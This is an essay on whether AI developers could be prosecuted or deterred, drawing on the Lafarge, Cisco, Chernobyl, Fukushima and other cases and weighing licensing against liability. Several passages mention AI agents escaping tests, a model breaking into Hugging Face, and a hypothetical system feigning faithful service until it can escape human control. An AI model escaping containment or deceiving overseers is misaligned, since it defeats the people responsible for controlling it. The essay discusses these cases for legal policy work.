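The French cement company Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it paid nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups, including Islamic State, so that trucks and workers could get through. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million.

On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It fined the company the maximum of €1.125 million, about a fifth of what the armed groups had received. The company and four former executives must jointly pay a further €4.57 million for breaching sanctions. The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five.

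The executives argued that the armed groups were extorting them, but the judges replied that Lafarge could have closed the factory as soon as it learned of the demands. The defence also said production had to continue for the sake of the Syrian staff. According to JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the presiding judge called this a "fallacious pretext", after employees had described kidnappings, snipers and threats of dismissal if they stayed at home. AI developers who say they are continuing for the public's benefit should expect a court to hear from members of the public, or at least to look for evidence that this was the real reason.

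The French convictions are not final because all nine defendants appealed (El Baghouani, 2026, *France : Lafarge et les huit autres condamnés font appel de leurs peines*). In May, an appeal court released Lafont and Herrault on bail until the new trial (CemNet, *Former Lafarge executives released pending Syria terrorism appeal*). No result of the appeal was publicly known by late November 2026. French investigators are also considering whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity.

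### Cisco and surveillance in China

The case closest to AI involves Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, sued it in 2011. They alleged that it had knowingly developed surveillance technology that enabled the Chinese authorities to find them, and that the authorities then tortured them. Most of the plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring certain claims in American federal courts over violations of international law.

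On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the suit, ruling in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) that only Congress, not judges, can create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute. One plaintiff had also sued two executives under a 1991 law against torturers. The Court held that this law covers a person who "subjects" someone to torture, but not one who only helps. The votes were 6–3 on the 1789 statute and 8–1 on the 1991 law, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*.

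After fifteen years, no court had decided whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs alleged. Foreigners who accuse an American AI company of helping their government persecute them will now have to rely mainly on ordinary injury law or on courts outside the United States. The ruling does not affect criminal prosecutions.

### "The counterfactual made me do it"

Tesch's lawyer asked the court for a lighter sentence, arguing that without Tesch the SS would have achieved its aims by other means. What Elmore calls the "Anthropic Defense", which blames China, rivals or market incentives, is a modern version of this plea. She complains that under it, the company only has to be "a tick above their worst competitor".

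The strong version of the argument is that one company's decision makes a difference because a careful developer takes the place of a careless one, invents safeguards that others copy, and has the expertise to tell governments what to require. A weaker version claims that the decision makes no difference.

To see what the strong version depends on, suppose a careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company closed, a careless rival might fill the gap with an extra model that has a 3% chance of causing one. Both figures are invented.

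- If the rival is certain to do so, closing the company triples the risk.
- If there is a 50% chance that it will, closing leaves an average risk of 1.5%, so staying open is still safer.
- If the chance is below one in three, closing is safer, because a third of 3% is 1%.

If the company is only slightly more careful than its rival, and the rival's model has a 1.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, staying open is safer only if the rival is at least 91% likely to replace the company if it closes. Staying open may also make rivals hurry. If this added 0.6 percentage points to the risk from models they were building anyway, the risk of staying open in the original example would rise from 1% to 1.6%. Closing would then be slightly safer at a 50% chance of replacement.

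In 2022 Anthropic had a chatbot ready and held it back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, which suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. On the other hand, Anthropic has since become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, which gives OpenAI a reason to move fast.

### Does the law accept the argument?

Someone who helps commit a crime cannot defend himself by arguing that it would have happened anyway. When sentencing Van Anraat, the presiding judge said he could not argue that "this would have happened even without his contribution" (Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). Similarly, a lookout is guilty of a burglary even if nobody comes down the street, and even if the burglars had a second lookout waiting.

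The argument that someone else would have caused the harm anyway also fails in a homicide case. Courts ask whether the specific harm that occurred would have happened without the defendant. If a company's AI agents black out Germany in January and people die, the company is not excused because a rival's agents would have done the same in March.

A developer might instead plead necessity, arguing that it took a smaller risk to prevent a larger one. American courts generally accept this defence only if the harm was imminent and there was no legal alternative. In 1991 a federal appeals court denied it to protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could have lobbied Congress. AI companies have far better access to Congress than those protesters had. A Chinese superintelligence that might arrive in a few years would also be hard to call imminent.

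The Model Penal Code also bars defendants who recklessly helped create an emergency from using necessity as a defense to a charge of recklessness. A prosecutor would argue that the developers started the race they were citing as the emergency.

The argument is more useful for disputing that the risk was unjustifiable. Even then, it supports working at the frontier more than it supports any particular shortcut, because a company that skips a test to keep up with its rivals gives up the carefulness that was supposed to justify working there.

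### Does it lessen the blame?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and work faster. Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to accept, and that this advice ignored how much a person's own actions matter to him.

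Even on utilitarian grounds, George helps only if he works more slowly than the other man would. That is difficult for an AI company, because it has to keep up with the leaders to influence them.

Gerstein, the SS officer who told Peters about the killings, was in some ways a real-life George. He said he had joined the SS to find out what it was doing. He ordered Zyklon B for it, but claimed to have destroyed some of the deliveries, and he risked his life by telling a Swedish diplomat about the murders. He died in French custody in 1945. In 1950, a German denazification court accepted that he had resisted, but ruled against him because he had not done everything he could to avoid taking part. The premier of his state cleared him in 1965.

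Gerstein would have been just as easy to replace if he had done the job for the pay. He deserves less blame because he apparently used his position to save people, at great risk to himself. A developer can make a similar case if it delays releases, publishes its safety methods and gives up revenue when its tests go badly. If it does none of these things, being replaceable hardly reduces its blame, just as a looter still has to return a television that somebody else would have taken.

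Another problem with the argument is that every company can use it. Each of five companies may be right that the other four would carry on without it, but together they have still created the danger. American developers cite China in this way, and their Chinese counterparts can do the same with America. A company that sincerely believes the race leaves it no choice should welcome being bound by an enforceable agreement to stop. Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown is some evidence of sincerity, though agreeing to real limits would be much better evidence.

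### Crimes under way and accidents nobody wants

Tesch, Van Anraat and the slave-labour employers served people who were already committing crimes. An AI developer usually risks an accident that would horrify both it and its customers. This makes the developer less blameworthy. It also makes knowledge much harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show what the developer thought would happen, whereas Tesch's prosecutors only had to show that he knew what his customer was already doing.

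The difference also makes it more defensible for AI developers to argue that someone else would have done the work if they hadn't, because a better developer might prevent an accident. There was no careful way to supply gas for murder, so a better supplier would not have saved anybody at Auschwitz.

In another respect the developer is worse placed than the suppliers. Tesch had no control over the gas once the SS had it, whereas a developer designs the safeguards, often runs the model on its own computers and can usually switch it off. If the customer is a government already persecuting people, the developer is a supplier like the others.

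## Would the threat of punishment make developers more careful?

A trial after an AI disaster would come too late to save the victims, just as Bruno Tesch's execution came too late to save anyone at Auschwitz. Supporters of prosecution hope that the threat of a trial would prevent the disaster, an effect known as deterrence. The threat might make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, but it is weakest against the worst ones. The trials that followed past disasters also give executives little reason to fear punishment.

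### The case for deterrence

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while strangers bear most of the risk. If its executives could go to prison, they would bear more of that risk. The threat would also give them a reason to look for precautions that nobody outside the company has thought of, since they know their systems better than a legislator does.

Slabe expects few convictions under his proposed offence and mainly wants it to change how the industry treats risk. A company harmed by an AI developer may have a business relationship with it to protect, but a prosecutor does not. Slabe notes that Hugging Face, a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage after the break-in instead of suing it.

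Weil makes a similar case for damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he wants a developer to wait six months for better safety tools if it sees even a one-in-a-million chance that a release will cause extinction. The government wouldn't need to know which tools. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, Anthropic told Californian lawmakers in 2024 that it preferred "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", with companies held responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil objects that nobody can sue after human extinction.

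Elmore predicts trials partly to frighten developers into stopping, and a commenter on Elmore's essay called that fear a "beautiful wellspring of motivation".

### How large is the threat?

A simple formula gives the penalty an executive can expect, on average, for taking a risk:

expected penalty = chance of disaster × chance that the courts survive it × chance of conviction × sanction

Suppose an executive is deciding whether to release a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If it does and the courts survive, there is a 20% chance that they will convict him, and the sentence is 20 years. These figures are invented, and only the size of the disaster changes in the table.

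| If the disaster happens | Average deaths from the release | Chance the courts survive | Expected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people die | 50 | 100% | 73 days |
| 100 million die | 5 million | 50% | 37 days |
| 7 billion die | 350 million | 1% | 18 hours |
| Everybody dies | 400 million | 0% | None |

The threat of punishment weakens as the number of deaths grows. A legislature can't compensate with longer sentences, because an executive can't serve more than a lifetime in prison.

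In the last row, the executive would die too. If he has 40 years left, a 5% chance of extinction shortens his life by two years on average. If he accepts that risk, he is unlikely to change his mind because of a few hours or days of expected imprisonment.

He may accept it because he doesn't believe the 5% figure. The first number in the formula is his own estimate of the risk, which may differ from the true risk. If he thinks the chance of the 1,000-death accident is 0.01%, his expected sentence falls from 73 days to about three and a half hours. The threat therefore has the least effect on the most confident developers, who may be the most dangerous.

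Punishing smaller failures would work better. Suppose letting an agent escape from a test were a crime with a six-month sentence. If the chance of an escape were 30% and the chance of conviction were 40%, the expected sentence would be 22 days, about thirty times the expected sentence for causing seven billion deaths. If the same precautions prevent both small escapes and catastrophes, a modest penalty for the escapes could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

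Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same link. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, courts can charge developers for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so the method would cover harms of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would cover harms of up to $100 billion. Weil also describes an AI system that pretends to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might cause no small accidents for which courts could punish its developer.

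### What happened after earlier disasters

| Disaster | Deaths | Time to first verdict | Convicted | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | More than 5,000 by the official count | 25½ years | Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and eight of its Indian managers, one already dead | Two years in prison for the seven survivors; small fines |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 within months; possibly thousands more from cancer | 15 months | Five plant managers and supervisors, and a state inspector | 2 to 10 years in labour camps |
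| L'Aquila earthquake, Italy, 2009 | 309 | 3½ years | Six scientists and a civil-protection official | Six years each, later overturned for the scientists |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan, 2011 | 44 in the criminal charges, all hospital patients | 8½ years | Nobody | None |
| Camp Fire, California, 2018 | 85 | 19 months | The power company PG&E | Fine of about $3.5 million |

Courts have mostly punished the people closest to the accident. At Chernobyl they convicted the plant's director and staff, but the reactor's designers never stood trial. A 1983 test at another plant had shown that inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. In 1992 an international group of safety advisers put much more of the blame on the design. An AI company's on-call engineers could likewise be tried for mishandling a system with faults that other people had built into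 it.

An executive in his forties has little to fear from a penalty that might arrive when he is seventy. Union Carbide's American chief executive, Warren Anderson, flew to Bhopal after the leak and was arrested. He left the country on bail, never returned, and died in Florida in 2014. The Indian managers received bail on the day of their sentencing, when several were in their seventies or older.

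PG&E's case was quicker because the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its worn-out power lines started the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. Prosecutors charged no executives, and the fine, though the maximum the law allowed, equaled about two hours of the company's earnings. PG&E was already on probation when the fire started, because a jury had convicted it of pipeline-safety crimes connected with a 2010 explosion that killed eight people. That conviction had not made it careful enough to prevent the fire. Civil claims hurt the company far more. It went into bankruptcy and agreed to provide $13.5 billion for fire victims, half of it in shares.

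The Fukushima acquittals are the most relevant to AI because the case depended on an uncertain warning. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the level the plant could withstand. Executives asked for more study. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anybody, but a panel of citizens forced a trial of three former executives. In 2019 the judges acquitted all three, ruling that the forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down. Japan's Supreme Court made the last acquittals final in 2025. An AI executive whose testers had warned of a 5% risk would make much the same argument.

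These trials suggest that the chance of convicting a senior executive is low, perhaps well below the 20% in the example. They can't show how many disasters the fear of prosecution prevented, because a prevented disaster doesn't lead to a trial.

### Certainty and severity

Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence, although in the formula doubling either has the same effect. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a mild but certain punishment deters better than a terrible one people hope to escape, and modern research on ordinary crime largely supports him. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters people, while making long sentences longer adds little. After New South Wales began random breath tests for drivers in 1982, fatal crashes fell by roughly a fifth.

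The evidence on companies is weaker. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched for every study on whether laws, inspections and penalties reduce corporate offending. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. None of the averages for punitive sanctions alone was statistically significant. Older and less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects.

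Combining several methods, such as inspections and penalties, did better. For companies, the correlation between such combinations and less offending was 0.11, which was statistically significant but explains only about 1% of the variation. Simpson and colleagues warn that most of their averages come from fewer than ten studies, so their results are poor evidence either way about whether punishment works.

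*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a later analysis that shares an author with the first, used 80 effects from 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy was the only single method that significantly deterred companies, though the results were inconsistent. Combinations of methods deterred more reliably. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on that analysis, describes the conclusions as credible and stresses inspections because they make detection more likely. A stronger study also supports inspections. In 2012, three economists reported that Californian workplaces the state had picked at random for safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than similar workplaces it had not picked.

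Most of this research concerns offences such as pollution and price-fixing, which happen often enough for companies to learn what they can get away with, so it offers little direct evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. But it suggests that legislators should worry first about detection, and AI incidents are easy to miss. According to Slabe, Anthropic found three earlier intrusions by its models only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face break-in. He also cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report that break-in.

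### Concealment and amnesty

Harsher penalties could discourage public warnings about AI, and they give a company more reason to hide an accident. Other industries deal with concealment by rewarding early disclosure. An American pilot who accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the mistake involved an accident or a crime. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The confessing company must still compensate its victims, but if it cooperates it can avoid the triple damages the others face.

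An AI law could combine these ideas. A developer that reported an agent's escape within three days, stopped the test and gave investigators its logs would avoid prosecution for the escape, though victims could still sue. The developer would lose this protection if it had intended the harm or had already reported the same fault and failed to fix it. Hiding an escape would be a separate crime, with a heavier penalty than the escape.

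Immunity would let some careless companies go unpunished. That is reasonable in exchange for an early warning about a fault in a widely used model, but much less so after a hundred people have died. In fatal cases, a legislature could offer companies a reduced fine instead of immunity, and let prosecutors charge the individuals responsible.

### Would careful people leave?

The L'Aquila prosecutions are the usual example of this danger. Italian prosecutors charged members of an expert commission that had met six days before the earthquake, after months of small tremors. When a court convicted them in 2012, the commission's president and several other members resigned, saying they could not work under such conditions.

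Prosecutors accused the experts of giving superficial advice that reassured people who would otherwise have slept outdoors, not of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody can do. Before the meeting, the civil-protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had said in a television interview that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. In 2014 the appeal judges cleared the six scientists and held only De Bernardinis responsible for false reassurance. He received a suspended two-year sentence, and Italy's highest court agreed with the appeal judges in 2015. A safety researcher who warns her managers about a model therefore has less to fear from this precedent than a spokesman who tells the public it is harmless.

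Still, two years under a six-year sentence is harsh even for people who eventually win. The formula also suggests that cautious people would leave AI companies first. A researcher who thinks a release has a 10% chance of killing people faces an expected penalty a thousand times larger than a colleague who puts the chance at 0.01%. If she resigns and he takes over her job, the threat has made the company less careful. Legislators could reduce this problem by aiming the offence at the people who decide on releases, and by protecting anyone who recorded an honest objection and took no part in overriding it.

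### Leaders with nothing left to lose

Suppose a company's AI agents have killed 200 people, and its chief executive expects to spend the rest of his life in prison. Another accident would add nothing to his sentence, so he might keep training in the hope that a more powerful model will make his company too important to punish, rather than shut everything down and wait for the police.

Dictators sometimes face this choice. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that after 1998, when international prosecution became more credible, rulers responsible for atrocities became much less likely than other rulers to go into exile. They had fewer safe places to retire to, so they had more reason to stay and fight. Chief executives have less power than dictators, because their directors can dismiss them and their engineers can refuse to work.

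Under the Model Penal Code, a kidnapper commits a less serious crime if he voluntarily releases the victim alive and in a safe place. An AI statute could likewise reduce the penalty for an executive who stopped a dangerous system before it did more damage. This would give him some incentive to stop it even after a disaster had begun.

A full amnesty for companies that stop developing advanced AI is harder to design. Training a frontier model is legal in most places, so there would be little to forgive, but an amnesty could make sense alongside a new ban. A government could promise not to use existing endangerment laws against companies that stopped by a set deadline, handed over their most dangerous models and explained how they had trained them. The offer would seem unjust to people who think these companies gambled with their lives. The government would also have to keep to the deadline,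 or companies would wait for the next offer.

### Retribution and violence

Two attacks in the United States in April 2026 brought violence over AI to national attention. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". No one had been arrested by September, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

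Four days later, prosecutors say, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. Nobody was hurt. The state charges, which include attempted murder, carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

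He was allegedly carrying a document that advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The article reports on McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Exame says the study counts both attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign.

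These cases don't show that talk of trials leads to violence. The passages from Moreno-Gama's essays quoted in The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) were about extinction, warriors and martyrs. He had also written that it was "time to actually act" on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that opposes advanced AI development. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and the group removed him after the attack. Industry rhetoric may also contribute. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argue that presenting disruptive AI as inevitable can make people desperate.

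A working legal route might reduce violence, because people have less reason to attack developers if they believe a court will hear their complaint. But campaigners who describe named executives as mass murderers awaiting punishment could encourage someone to attack those executives instead of waiting for a court. Campaigners can argue for new criminal offences, fair trials and limits on punishment without circulating lists of people they want prosecuted. They should also condemn attacks promptly, because violence is wrong and would make their cause easier to dismiss.

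### Punishing afterwards or checking beforehand

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four factors for deciding whether to regulate a danger in advance or make people pay for harm afterwards. Making a company pay afterwards works best if it understands the risk better than a regulator does, can afford the damages and is likely to face a claim. It also saves the cost of supervising companies that never hurt anyone.

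Frontier developers know more than regulators, which is a reason to make them pay or punish them after harm occurs rather than regulate them beforehand. Weil relies heavily on this point, and argues that regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and after the worst ones nobody could bring a claim. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

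Under a licensing system, a regulator can stop a company before a disaster by withdrawing its permission to continue as soon as it fails a test. The penalty then doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens or the courts survive it. Licensing is therefore the better tool for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It would have to cover training and internal testing as well as release, because the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Licensing makes less sense for a customer-service chatbot that might give somebody a wrong refund, because waiting months for a licence would cost far more than letting the customer sue.

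Audits work well for dangers that outsiders can check, such as an unsealed test network or staff who don't answer alarms. They are less useful against faults that nobody yet knows how to detect, and a company may learn to satisfy its auditor without becoming safer. Compulsory insurance is most useful for accidents that are serious but that an insurer could afford to cover. The AXRP interviewer uses a rough figure of $10 million per life, at which a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. The insurer would have no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that limit.

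Some dangers need rules in advance because no one could ever trace them to one company in a lawsuit. Weil's example is a developer that publishes a model or research that helps its competitors catch up, which pushes the leading companies to release new products carelessly. Even if one of those products later kills people, the victims' families could not plausibly sue the developer that published the model or research.

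Checking beforehand can fail too. One of the six men convicted over Chernobyl was the state's own inspector, and a commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed Fukushima partly on collusion between Tepco and its regulators. AI regulators would also depend on the companies for information and might hope to work for them later. Criminal law can help by punishing anyone who deceives an inspector or ignores a licence condition. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a jury acquitted the mining company's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of the more serious charges but convicted him of conspiring to break mine-safety rules, and he served a year in prison. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had caused the deaths, and with better inspections they might have charged him before the explosion.
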